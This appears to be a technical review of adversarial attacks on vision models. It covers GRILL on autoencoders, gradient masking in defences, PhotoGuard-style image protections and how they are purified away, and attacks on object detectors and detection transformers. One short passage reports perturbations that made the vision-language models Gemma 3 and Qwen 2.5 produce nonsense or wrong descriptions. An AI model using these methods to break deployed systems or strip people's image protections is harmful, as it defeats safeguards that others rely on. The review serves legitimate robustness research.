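| DiffAE | 0.33 | 89.1 | 99.9 |

With a budget of 0.04, GRILL did more than eight times as much damage to NVAE as the best previous attack. The earlier version of the paper reports a gain of only 52% for that budget because it compares the best attack with the runner-up, which was GRILL with a different distance measure. The β-VAE results changed in the other direction, with GRILL's lead falling from as much as 41% in the earlier version to almost nothing in the revision. The size of the gains is therefore uncertain, but GRILL is well ahead on NVAE in both versions.

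The NVAE figures are consistent with a harmful region that starts some distance from the clean image. The damage GRILL caused nearly tripled when the budget rose by 14%, from 0.035 to 0.04, whereas in a linear network it would also have grown by 14%. GRILL's results at 0.035 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.4 around an average of 18.7, as might happen if some cases had crossed a threshold and others hadn't.

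Comparing networks is harder because the budgets differ. A budget of 0.33 for DiffAE is a third of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a sixth if they run from −1 to 1. Either is far more than the 8/255 common in attacks on image networks. When the researchers computed a separate perturbation for each photograph, a budget of 0.08 was enough to deform the faces that DiffAE reconstructed. With a budget of 0.04, GRILL often made NVAE's reconstructions look like noise, while earlier attacks caused little visible change. But the researchers picked these examples to show the most striking differences, and they acknowledge that GRILL's advantage shrinks at very small budgets.

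All the attacks on NVAE and DiffAE used gradients from the encoder only, so the comparison doesn't include an attack that targets the output using gradients from the whole network. Such an attack might have found some of the same damage, just as DRAW was much easier to attack in 2018 when the target was its output instead of its latent code.

### Do small singular values explain the gains?

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues approximated the singular values of each network's weight matrices. Several layers of NVAE had values close to zero, although its training had limited the largest ones. The β-VAE and β-TCVAE had moderately small values, and DiffAE's encoder was well conditioned except for its last layer.

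This matches NVAE's place at the top of the ranking, but fits the rest less well. In the revised results, GRILL gained more on DiffAE than on the β-VAE, even though most of DiffAE's encoder was better conditioned. The networks also differ in depth, architecture and training, so a link between conditioning and gains across five of them is weak evidence that conditioning causes the gains. How a gradient passes through a layer also depends on the activation functions as well as the weights, and a small singular value does no harm if the useful part of the signal travels in other directions.

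The researchers also plotted histograms of the gradients. On NVAE, the gradients of the latent attack clustered tightly around zero, while GRILL's were spread more widely. Part of that difference could come from the scale of the losses. GRILL's loss is a product of distances that may be large, and multiplying a loss by 100 makes every gradient 100 times larger without changing the direction of the attack. The shape of the histogram is more informative because rescaling doesn't affect it. GRILL's gradients had lower kurtosis, which means fewer values were extreme compared with the rest, so the attack was getting a usable signal from more of the pixels.

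When the researchers removed D_out from the formula, leaving only the sum of the layer distances, the attack became weaker. GRILL also beat a plain sum that included the output distance. These tests show that the multiplication helps, but they do not show that it helps by restoring vanished gradients, because it also changes how the attack balances distances of different sizes.

Another ablation tests the explanation more directly. The researchers gave the layers equal weights, random weights, or weights that fell as the layer's condition number rose. Favouring the well-conditioned layers increased the damage to NVAE and made little difference to DiffAE, as the theory predicts. A better test would be to train two copies of the same autoencoder, keep one copy's singular values away from zero, and see whether GRILL's advantage disappears on that copy.

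### Attacking an autoencoder while its defence is running

An attack that works on an undefended network may fail once a defence is added. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore call for adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues ran such attacks against the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo defence, which moves an attacked code towards one whose decoded picture matches the input. They took the best earlier attack and the best form of GRILL for each network and optimised both again with the defence in place:

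maximise ‖D(x′) − D(x)‖ subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where D is the autoencoder together with its defence. GRILL caused up to 102% more distortion than the earlier attack on NVAE and up to 78% more on the β-VAE.

With the defence, distortion was still generally lower than in the undefended test, except on NVAE, where the defence made little difference. The researchers suggest that NVAE's ill-conditioning caused this.

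The gain on the β-VAE is more surprising, because GRILL had almost no advantage there without the defence. The defence may have weakened the gradients that the earlier attack relied on. It evaluates the decoder many times in a row, and Athalye and colleagues found that defences that evaluate a network repeatedly often make gradients vanish or explode. It also moves the code at random, so the gradient from a single run may be misleading.

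If so, an even stronger attack may exist. Athalye and colleagues attacked a classifier that switched off neurons at random. They averaged the gradient over ten random runs at every step and fixed a numerical problem, which together cut the classifier's accuracy to 0%. The 102% and 78% gains show that the older attack underestimated the damage, but they don't set an upper limit on it.

### Classifiers have looked too robust for the same reason

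A network has masked gradients if its gradients are of little use for finding adversarial perturbations, even though such perturbations exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine classifier defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, staying within the limits on perturbation size that the defences' designers had set.

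Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients. It may include a step without a usable derivative, such as rounding pixel values. It may be random, so that each run gives a different gradient. Or it may involve such a long computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. PixelDefend, an example of the last kind, uses a generative network to move each image towards a more probable one before classifying it. Its designers reported 46% accuracy under attack and considered an attack through the whole system impractical. Athalye and colleagues ran this step as usual but replaced it with a simpler function when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 9%.

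In these cases, a defence added to the classifier masked the gradients. NVAE had no such defence, and if Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues are right, its ordinary layers were enough to mask them.

Masking can also arise in classifiers that weren't designed to stop attacks. Quantised networks store their weights with low precision to save memory and computing time. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) found that these networks appeared robust only because gradients vanished on the way through them. To fix this, Gupta and Ajanthan rescaled the network's logits during the attack. Suppose there are two classes and the top logit is 20 higher than the other. Softmax then gives the second class a probability of about 0.000000002, and the loss has almost no gradient. Dividing both logits by 10 raises this probability to 0.12 without changing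 which class comes first. Attacks with this kind of rescaling fooled quantised networks nearly every time. An autoencoder doesn't end in a softmax, so GRILL has to get its extra signal from the intermediate layers.

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs for evaluators. For example, a one-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or random search may find perturbations that a gradient-based attack missed. Both checks apply to autoencoders unchanged. Another check is that an attack with an unlimited budget should succeed on every image. This one needs adapting, because an untargeted attack on an autoencoder has no success rate. An evaluator could instead require the attack to do at least as much damage as fading in a different photograph. The code attack on DRAW appears to have failed this test.

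In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating five of these signs as a sufficient test, since some networks with masked gradients show none of them. They studied defences that inject random noise into a network, and a VAE similarly adds noise to its code by design.

GRILL also worked on two models that answer questions about pictures, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, though Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. Gemma correctly recognised an unaltered photograph of the Salar de Uyuni, a salt flat in Bolivia, but some of GRILL's perturbations made it answer with repeated nonsense. The researchers write that ordinary output attacks mostly changed the wording slightly, but in one of their printed examples, such an attack made Gemma describe Inca terraces in Peru. Both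 models choose each piece of their answer from a fixed vocabulary, much as a classifier chooses a label, so any weakness that GRILL exposes in them isn't specific to networks that output continuous numbers.

GRILL's gains are all over other attacks on autoencoders. Even the eightfold gain on NVAE doesn't show that NVAE is easier to attack than a classifier, because the researchers attacked no image classifiers, and weak attacks have made classifiers look too robust as well. A fair comparison would require attacking each network with a method that handles its particular gradient problems.

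The 2016 experiment and much of the 2018 test used small VAEs that are more like the β-VAE than like NVAE. The revised β-VAE results give little reason to think that vanishing gradients greatly inflated the scores of those small networks, although the 2016 and 2018 attacks were targeted and GRILL is not. Claims about deep hierarchical models are less secure, because Willetts and colleagues tested one such model, the Seatbelt-VAE, by attacking its codes, and attacks on codes fell short on NVAE.

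## The autoencoder inside latent diffusion image generators

Most of the autoencoders in the earlier experiments were small research models. Stable Diffusion and similar image generators contain an autoencoder trained on large, varied collections of pictures. Since 2023 many researchers have attacked it, usually to stop people from editing pictures without permission. Small perturbations easily shift the code it produces for a picture, but it is less clear how much they damage its reconstructions, because most studies scored edited pictures instead.

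### How a latent diffusion model edits a picture

To generate pictures by removing noise, a diffusion model uses a network called the denoiser, which learns to predict the random noise in an image. A latent diffusion model does this with an autoencoder's codes instead of pixels, which takes much less computation. One common way to edit a picture with it works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the picture into a code z.
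2. The software mixes in random noise n: z′ = √a · z + √(1 − a) · n. The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a allows a larger edit.
3. The denoiser removes the noise in many steps, guided by a written prompt.
4. The decoder turns the resulting code into a picture.

Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses a 512 by 512 colour picture from 786,432 pixel values to a latent code of 16,384 numbers. A perturbation added to the picture can reach the denoiser only through this encoder.

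### PhotoGuard's two attacks

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, proposed that people perturb their photographs before posting them. As with protection against colourisation, the picture's owner is the attacker. Their software, PhotoGuard, offers two attacks. The encoder attack gives the photograph the code of a plain grey image:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

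Here E is the encoder, δ the perturbation and z_target the grey image's code. Apart from the fixed budget, this is nearly the attack that Tabacof and colleagues used on small autoencoders in 2016. The diffusion attack targets the finished edit instead:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the whole process from encoder to decoder. Computing gradients through every denoising step needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card has, so the researchers used only a few steps.

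They tested both attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 16/255 and 200 gradient steps. They made 60 edits of protected pictures and compared them with edits of the unprotected originals made with the same random seeds. The table includes the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures using features from a pretrained network. A higher FID or a lower PSNR means the perturbation changed the edits more.

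| Perturbation | FID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.6 | 19.2 dB |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 14.9 dB |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 13.6 dB |

The encoder attack produced about 2.7 times the squared error that random noise did, and the diffusion attack about 3.7 times. Even random noise changed the edits by roughly 28 brightness levels, probably because a generator, like a colouriser, can produce several plausible pictures.

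When the prompt asked for two men at a wedding, the image generated after the encoder attack still showed two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws. The diffusion attack removed the suits as well. Changing the code therefore disrupted the model's use of the photograph more than its use of the prompt.

### Is the encoder or the denoiser the weak point?

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, concluded that the encoder is much more vulnerable than the denoiser. They attacked a latent diffusion model using cartoons, artworks, landscapes and portraits, with a budget of 16/255 and 100 gradient steps. On a common scale for pixels and codes, the largest change in the code was up to ten times the largest change in the picture.

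They then tried to attack the denoiser directly by perturbing the code, but its noise predictions remained reasonable even with nearly ten times the pixel budget.

A third test supports the same conclusion. AdvDM, an existing attack, is designed to make the denoiser's predictions wrong, and it computes gradients through both the denoiser and the encoder. Xue and colleagues skipped the denoiser's derivatives, which halved the memory and cut the time per picture from about 65 seconds to 30. At the mildest editing strength, the FID of the edits fell only from 252 to 243, compared with 62 for unprotected pictures. PhotoGuard's encoder attack, with a patterned target instead of a grey one, reached an FID of 342 without using the denoiser.

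If the encoder is the weak point, diffusion models that work directly on pixels should resist these attacks. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, attacked three latent diffusion models and three pixel-based ones. The table shows the FID of the edits, where a higher score than without the attack means damage.

| Model | Works on | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
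| DiT | Codes | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Codes | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Codes | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

DiT and Guided Diffusion are the closest match, since both were trained on ImageNet and work at 256 by 256 pixels. The DeepFloyd results are weaker evidence because stage I handles only 64 by 64 pixel images, and stage II also receives a small copy of the image, which the researchers left unperturbed.

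The result fits the earlier finding that denoisers amplify perturbations much less than most other image networks. Xue and Chen also tried PhotoGuard's diffusion attack and an improved targeted attack on the pixel models, and both failed. A better attack might still succeed, because a diffusion model's random noise and repeated denoising can mask its gradients.

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) reports attacks on each module of Stable Diffusion. Those aimed at the denoiser were consistently effective when the model generated variations of a picture. This is compatible with the previous finding, though it seems to contradict it, because the perturbations also passed through the encoder. An attack aimed at the denoiser's output can take effect mainly by shifting the code.

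### A shifted code and a spoiled reconstruction

A large shift in the code doesn't necessarily spoil the reconstruction. Suppose a perturbation of length 1 shifts the code by 10. If the decoder shrinks changes in that direction to a tenth, the reconstruction moves by 1, no more than if the autoencoder had copied the perturbation. If the decoder doubles them, the reconstruction moves by 20. An editor could fail in either case, because its denoiser works on the code, not on the reconstruction.

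Xue and colleagues measured the code shift and the edits, but they only showed pictures of plain reconstructions and did not measure the damage to them. In these examples, the attack visibly spoiled the reconstructions of protected pictures, which had the same blurring, bright colours or target patterns as the edits.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) report apparently contrary evidence about the code in *VOID*. They estimated Lipschitz constants for the encoders of five latent diffusion models. The constants were between 0.63 and 0.88 for the mean of the code, which suggests that the encoder shrinks perturbations, but between 3.9 and 12.8 for the spread of the code.

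The shrinking may be compatible with the tenfold shift, because the code has 48 times fewer entries than the picture, so a perturbation can shrink in total length while changing each entry more. If the constants refer to L2 lengths, Stable Diffusion 1's value of 0.67 means that a typical change of 1 unit per pixel value can produce a typical change of about 4.7 units per code entry. Xue and colleagues also compared the largest changes, which can be well above the typical ones.

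Qiu and colleagues found that existing protections with a budget of 8/255 give an average cosine similarity of about 0.65 between the codes of protected and original pictures, where 1 would mean that the codes point in the same direction. They take this as a sign that the original picture survives in the code, but the shift is also large. If the two codes are equally long, the difference between them is 84% of that length.

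Their own attack, VOID, increases the spread of the code and weakens the prompt's influence on the denoiser. It reduced the similarity to about zero and raised the average FID of the generated pictures to 365, compared with 113 for the best earlier protection, 28 for PhotoGuard and 14 for random noise. Camuto and colleagues had found that attacks on small VAEs caused most of their damage by changing the mean, so whether the mean or the spread is more sensitive may depend on the autoencoder. An editor that uses the mean code without sampling would avoid the added spread.

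In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) come closest to comparing the two kinds of damage. They attacked detectors that rely on a generator's autoencoder reconstructing the generator's own pictures more accurately than real photographs. One attack moved the code as far as possible from its original value, and the other maximised the perceptual distance between the attacked picture and its reconstruction. They ran both for 20 steps on 300 generated pictures, using the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.

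With budgets of 3/255 or 4/255, the detectors did no better than guessing. Attacking the reconstruction was significantly more effective than shifting the code, though the comparison isn't quite even, because at 3/255 the reconstruction attack also altered the input more visibly. For one detector using the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder, the reconstruction error stopped increasing once the budget for shifting the code reached about 4/255.

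Despite these results, the reconstructions may still have been recognisable. A detector can only guess once the reconstruction error for generated pictures is about as large as for ordinary photographs, which these autoencoders reconstruct well. The researchers also compared each reconstruction with the attacked picture, so a perturbation that the autoencoder copied faithfully added no error.

| Study | Code shift | Plain reconstruction | Edited or generated pictures |
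|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | Attacked, but not scored | Not scored | Scored |
| Xue and colleagues | Measured | Shown as pictures | Scored |
| Xue and Chen | Not scored | Not scored | Scored |
| Qiu and colleagues | Measured | Not scored | Scored |
| Demchenko and colleagues | Attacked, but not scored | Scored through detectors | Not scored |

### Newer editors can ignore a shifted code

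PhotoGuard's encoder attack no longer prevents edits in some recent systems. In *Copying As Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) tested it on FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit, whose autoencoders store 16 and 48 numbers, respectively, at each position of the code. Both editors use a transformer that reads the prompt, the original picture's code and the unfinished new picture together.

The paper also introduces an attack called CaD, which makes the transformer's early layers attend almost entirely to the original picture. The model then tends to copy the picture instead of editing it. The table shows the share of edits that a vision-language model judged successful, with a budget of 12/255 for both attacks.

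| Editor and pictures | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | CaD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext, portraits | 82.0% | 78.0% | 16.0% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, full-body pictures | 81.6% | 81.8% | 5.1% |
| FIBO Edit, portraits | 80.0% | 82.3% | 18.3% |
| FIBO Edit, full-body pictures | 81.8% | 81.3% | 56.4% |

PhotoGuard's failure doesn't show that the newer encoders are robust. CaD also changes only the picture, so its perturbation passes through the same encoder, and it had a large effect. PhotoGuard had some effect too. On full-body pictures, it lowered the similarity between the original and edited faces from 0.78 to 0.57 with FLUX.1 Kontext and from 0.84 to 0.46 with FIBO Edit. The editors could apparently follow the prompt even when the code represented the person badly. Abdel Magid and colleagues don't report how far PhotoGuard moved the codes, so their test can't show whether newer autoencoders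 are harder to shift. The detector experiments suggest that at least the reconstructions of newer autoencoders are still easy to disturb.

### Removing the perturbation

Someone who wants to edit a protected picture can first try to remove the perturbation, which researchers call purification. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) found that JPEG compression could defeat PhotoGuard's encoder attack. Compression worked less well in tests by Xue and Chen, who used a budget of 16/255. PhotoGuard raised the FID of the edits from 166 to 375, and compression lowered it only to 359. GrIDPure, which adds a little noise and removes it with a pixel-based diffusion model, lowered it to 220. Doing the same with a latent diffusion model raised it to 385, which would be expected if the perturbation misleads the purifier's own encoder.

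Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested purification on 2,100 editing tasks, also with a budget of 16/255. The table shows how closely Stable Diffusion 1.5's edits of PhotoGuard-protected pictures matched its edits of the originals.

| Treatment before editing | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 dB | 69.9 |
| JPEG compression | 16.4 dB | 47.4 |
| Retrained encoder | 16.9 dB | 33.7 |
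| EditorClean | 17.5 dB | 33.9 |
| JPEG compression of an unprotected picture | 22.2 dB | 14.4 |

EditorClean adds light noise to the picture and uses a version of Flux to redraw it without the noise. This halved the FID, but the last row shows that edits of the cleaned pictures still differed from edits of the originals by more than compression alone would cause. The researchers' phrase "edit freely" is somewhat too strong for PhotoGuard, although EditorClean did better against the other five protections.

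Zhao and colleagues retrained the encoder on about 2,000 ordinary pictures with random noise added, so that it would give each noisy picture the code of the clean one. They left the decoder unchanged and used no protected pictures. About an hour of training undid much of PhotoGuard's effect, so at least part of the encoder's sensitivity comes from how it was trained and isn't necessary for compressing pictures. However, the perturbations were made for the original encoder, and a picture's owner who knew about the retrained one could attack it directly.

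Other researchers have retrained the autoencoder. *CAT* (2025) trains it to reconstruct protected pictures accurately, which is meant to correct their distorted codes. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) makes only the encoder more robust, so that the existing decoder and diffusion model still work with it.

Picture owners can try to design perturbations that survive purification. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) attempts this and explains that it is difficult because a purifier that works on pixels has no vulnerable encoder to attack, and attacks are much weaker without the encoder's gradients. The owner also has to choose the perturbation before publishing the picture, while an editor can try one purifier after another.

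## Object detectors: attacking class scores and box positions

An object detector outputs both class labels and box coordinates, so an attacker can compute gradients for the labels, the coordinates, or both. Researchers can therefore compare classification and regression inside one network, using the same photographs and perturbation budget. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) recount in *Detection as Regression* that detectors looked much more robust than classifiers in early work on physical objects such as stop signs, until later attacks broke them.

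### From many candidate boxes to a short list

Most detectors first produce far more boxes than there are objects in the picture. As Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, the training loss usually has three terms:

- The class loss is typically cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30.
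- The box loss compares the four predicted coordinates with the true ones. A common choice is the smooth L1 loss, which for an error z is z²/2 if |z| is below 1 and |z| − ½ otherwise.
- The objectness loss penalises a wrong estimate of whether a box contains any object at all.

An attacker can raise any of these terms by changing the image. At test time, many detectors also remove duplicate boxes with a procedure called non-maximum suppression (NMS):

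1. Discard every box whose objectness score is below a threshold.
2. Output the remaining box with the highest score.
3. Discard the boxes that overlap it heavily, since they probably mark the same object.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no boxes are left.

Because of this filter, an attack on the scores can also move the boxes. Suppose a detector has two overlapping candidates for a car, a well-placed one with a score of 0.8 and a badly placed one with 0.6. NMS keeps the first. If a perturbation changes the scores to 0.6 and 0.7, NMS keeps the second, so the output box changes position although neither candidate moved. Winter and colleagues describe ShiftAttack, which works this way. Another attack, Daedalus, shrinks the candidate boxes so that they no longer overlap, and they all pass the filter as false detections.

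### One pixel can separate a hit from a miss

To decide whether a box is in the right place, evaluators use the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area shared by the two boxes / total area they cover together

The intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they don't touch. If a box 100 pixels wide shifts sideways by 33 pixels, the shared part is 67 pixels wide and the total is 133, so the IoU is 67/133, or 0.504. At 34 pixels it is 66/134, or 0.493. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the box shifted by 33 pixels counts as correct and the one shifted by 34 counts as a failure. If a 100-by-100 box shifts both sideways and downwards, it passes at 18 pixels in each direction and fails at 19.

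The threshold provides a margin that other regression tasks lack, although evaluators chose it by convention. An attack that moves a box by 30 pixels counts as a complete failure and one that moves it by 34 as a complete success, much as an attack on a classifier either changes the label or does not.

The standard accuracy score, mean average precision (mAP), builds on this rule by counting a detection as correct if its class is right and its IoU is above the threshold. For each class, the evaluator ranks all detections by confidence and goes down the list, computing precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes.

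Suppose a photograph contains two dogs and the detector outputs three "dog" boxes, ranked by confidence, of which the first and third are correct. Precision is 1 when the detector has found one dog and 2/3 when it has found both, so the average precision is about 0.83. If a perturbation pushes the most confident box one pixel past the threshold, only the third box is still correct, and the average precision drops to 0.17.

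The main score for COCO, a widely used collection of photographs with 80 object categories, is less abrupt because it averages results over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Shifting the 100-pixel box sideways by 10 pixels gives an IoU of 0.82, which meets seven of the ten thresholds.

The box loss has no such threshold, so an attack that maximises it may keep pushing one box further from its object while leaving another just inside the limit. For example, shifting one box by 60 pixels and leaving a second alone causes one failure. Shifting both by 34 pixels causes two failures, with only 8 pixels more movement in total.

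### Attacking either loss destroys the predictions

In 2017, Cihang Xie and colleagues published Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), one of the first gradient-based attacks on detectors. It extended attacks on classifiers to detection by applying a classification loss to the detector's many candidate boxes. It did not directly attack the boxes' positions.

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared attacks on the classification loss with attacks on the localisation loss. Their main target was SSD, a detector that makes all its predictions in one pass. Its shared base network processes the image and feeds two branches, one predicting classes and the other box coordinates. They tested it on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes, using an IoU threshold of 0.5 and an attack budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255.

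On clean images the detector had an mAP of 72.1. PGD on the class loss alone reduced it to 1.5, PGD on the box loss alone reduced it to 0.0, and DAG reduced it to 0.3. Even with a budget of 2 levels, the mAP fell to about 4. Zhang and Wang did not report PGD on the sum of both losses, but they tested RAP, an existing attack that combines class and box terms differently. RAP left an mAP of 6.6, so combining the two kinds of error does not necessarily do more damage than attacking one. They also did not test random noise of the same size.

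Zhang and Wang attacked each loss with a single gradient step and examined the candidates before NMS. Attacking the class loss also made the boxes less accurate, and attacking the box loss also made the labels less accurate. They offer two reasons why attacking one loss is enough to ruin the final detections. The first is that both branches depend on the same base network, so a perturbation that disturbs it affects both outputs. The second is that NMS then uses scores and positions together.

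### Two gradients that partly disagree

Zhang and Wang compared the gradients of the class loss and the box loss at each pixel. The two gradients differed in size and often in direction. When they ran many attacks from random starting points around one image, the results for the two losses formed groups that only partly overlapped.

In a made-up image with three pixels, suppose that raising each pixel by one level changes the class loss by 4, −2 and 1, and the box loss by 4, 1 and −2. An attacker who may move each pixel by one level has these options:

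| Loss attacked | Pixel changes | Rise in class loss | Rise in box loss | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss | +1, −1, +1 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Box loss | +1, +1, −1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Sum of both | +1, −1, −1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Attacking the sum of the class and box losses raises the total loss most, but it raises each loss less than attacking that loss alone would.

Zhang and Wang concluded that adversarial training should keep the two attacks apart. Their method treats each training image as follows:

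1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Take one gradient step that raises the class loss, and separately one that raises the box loss.
3. Compute the total loss for both perturbed images and keep the image with the higher total.
4. Train the detector on that image.

They compared this with training on only one kind of attack and with training on the summed loss, the direct counterpart of adversarial training for classifiers. The table shows mAP, so higher is better.

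| Training | Clean images | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Class-loss attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Box-loss attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Attacks on the sum | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| The more damaging of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Choosing the more damaging attack gave the best or nearly the best result in every attacked column, but reduced accuracy on clean images by a third. Training on the sum did worse, which Zhang and Wang attribute to conflicting gradients. The three-pixel example suggests that something else may contribute. Images that raise the total loss most may be the hardest to learn from, which could explain the low clean score but not why that detector was also weaker under attack.

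For both kinds of attack, training on the other kind protected the detector better than training on the same kind. Under the box-loss attack, the detector trained on class-loss attacks kept an mAP of 32.2, compared with 26.5 for the one trained on box-loss attacks. Under the class-loss attack, the detector trained on box-loss attacks did slightly better, with 23.7 compared with 21.8. This fits the idea that much of the weakness lies in the shared base network.

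*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) re-evaluated this defence and two successors with stronger attacks and found that all three were less robust than originally reported.

### The box branch was not clearly harder to attack

On the ordinary detector, the box-loss attack was at least as effective as the class-loss attack. The difference between 0.0 and 1.5 is too small to rank them, because both attacks reduced the detector's accuracy to almost nothing. A smaller perturbation budget or fewer steps would allow a better comparison.

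The box-loss attack did less damage than the class-loss attack on every adversarially trained detector. The gap was 10.4 points for the detector trained on class-loss attacks and 2.8 points for the detector trained on whichever of the two attacks did more damage. Box positions may therefore be slightly harder to attack after adversarial training.

The scoring rule could also produce such a gap, because a box can move by a third of its width and still count as correct, while any wrong label counts as an error. The attack on the box loss may also have kept moving boxes that already counted as wrong, which would not lower mAP further. Since this attack also changed labels, mAP alone can't be used to determine how much of the damage came from moved boxes. An evaluator could measure that by recomputing mAP with the attacked coordinates and the clean class scores.

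The amplification factors used for autoencoders don't help measure attacks on box positions. An autoencoder's input and output are both brightness values, so the ratio of their changes is meaningful. A detector turns a change in brightness into a change in position, and there is no natural way to convert brightness levels into pixels of displacement.

### Sixty-one detectors under the same attacks

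Zhang and Wang tested a handful of detectors, while DetecBench, the detection part of *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, covers 61, from Faster R-CNN in the mid-2010s to models from 2024. It attacks them on COCO with PGD and with BIM, which is PGD without the random start. Each attack had a budget of 8/255 and took 20 steps, though the damage seemed to level off after about 10. A detector's reliability score is the lower of its mAPs under the two attacks.

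Detectors with higher clean accuracy were not consistently more robust. The benchmark's discussion describes a weak positive correlation between clean accuracy and reliability, but then concludes that there is none. A few accurate detectors, including DINO and GLIP, did stand out, but only with large backbones (the part of a detector that extracts features from the image). Under the single-step attack FGSM, most detectors with higher clean accuracy also kept a higher mAP, but this advantage may reflect the weakness of a one-step attack.

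Transformer backbones, which use attention to relate distant parts of an image, were marginally more reliable than convolutional ones. Model size had only a moderate effect. The combination of detector and backbone can make a large difference. For example, the detector TOOD was relatively reliable with Swin, a transformer backbone, but among the least reliable with ConvNeXt, a convolutional one.

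The benchmark presents the mAP of detectors under attack in graphs rather than tables, so it is better for comparing detectors than for finding exactly how much mAP each one loses. It also omits attacks designed for detectors, because many work only on certain architectures and would need adapting for others. Its designers consider this acceptable for ranking detectors but list it as a limitation, since generic attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection. *DetectSec*, an earlier platform with 13 attacks and 18 detectors, found that many conclusions about classifiers did not carry over to detectors. For example, targeted attacks were stronger than untargeted ones against two-stage detectors, which first propose regions and then classify them.

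### Detection transformers with known weights

DETR, a transformer-based detector, outputs a set of boxes directly, without using NMS to remove duplicates. It uses a softmax for the classes and a function that keeps each coordinate within the image. If duplicate removal were a major reason older detectors are fragile, DETR should be harder to break.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) attacked four versions of DETR using only the class loss. Ten steps of PGD with a limit of 10/255 reduced the standard version's score from 42.0 to 7.0 on COCO and from 37.8 to 3.4 on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes.

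They also designed an attack that adds the box loss and an IoU loss, computed at DETR's intermediate layers as well as its output. It builds on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation instead of using up a fixed budget. The table compares the new attack with the strongest setting of the original one.

| Version of DETR | COCO: class loss only | COCO: with box terms | KITTI: class loss only | KITTI: with box terms |
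|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| R50-DC5 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| R101 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| R101-DC5 | 8.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

For all four versions, the attack with box terms was stronger on COCO and weaker on KITTI. It also differed in starting point, weights and use of intermediate layers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the box terms. The results give no evidence that an attacker who ignores the coordinates misses a large, separate weakness.

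Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, did attack the sum of the class and box losses. Their attack, AFOG, multiplies the perturbation at each pixel by a weight learned during the attack, so that the perturbation concentrates on the regions where changes do the most damage. Of two variants with narrower goals, one makes all detections vanish and the other creates false ones. The table shows the mAP on COCO after ten steps for six of the twelve detectors they tested.

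| Detector | Clean | AFOG | Vanishing variant | False-detection variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
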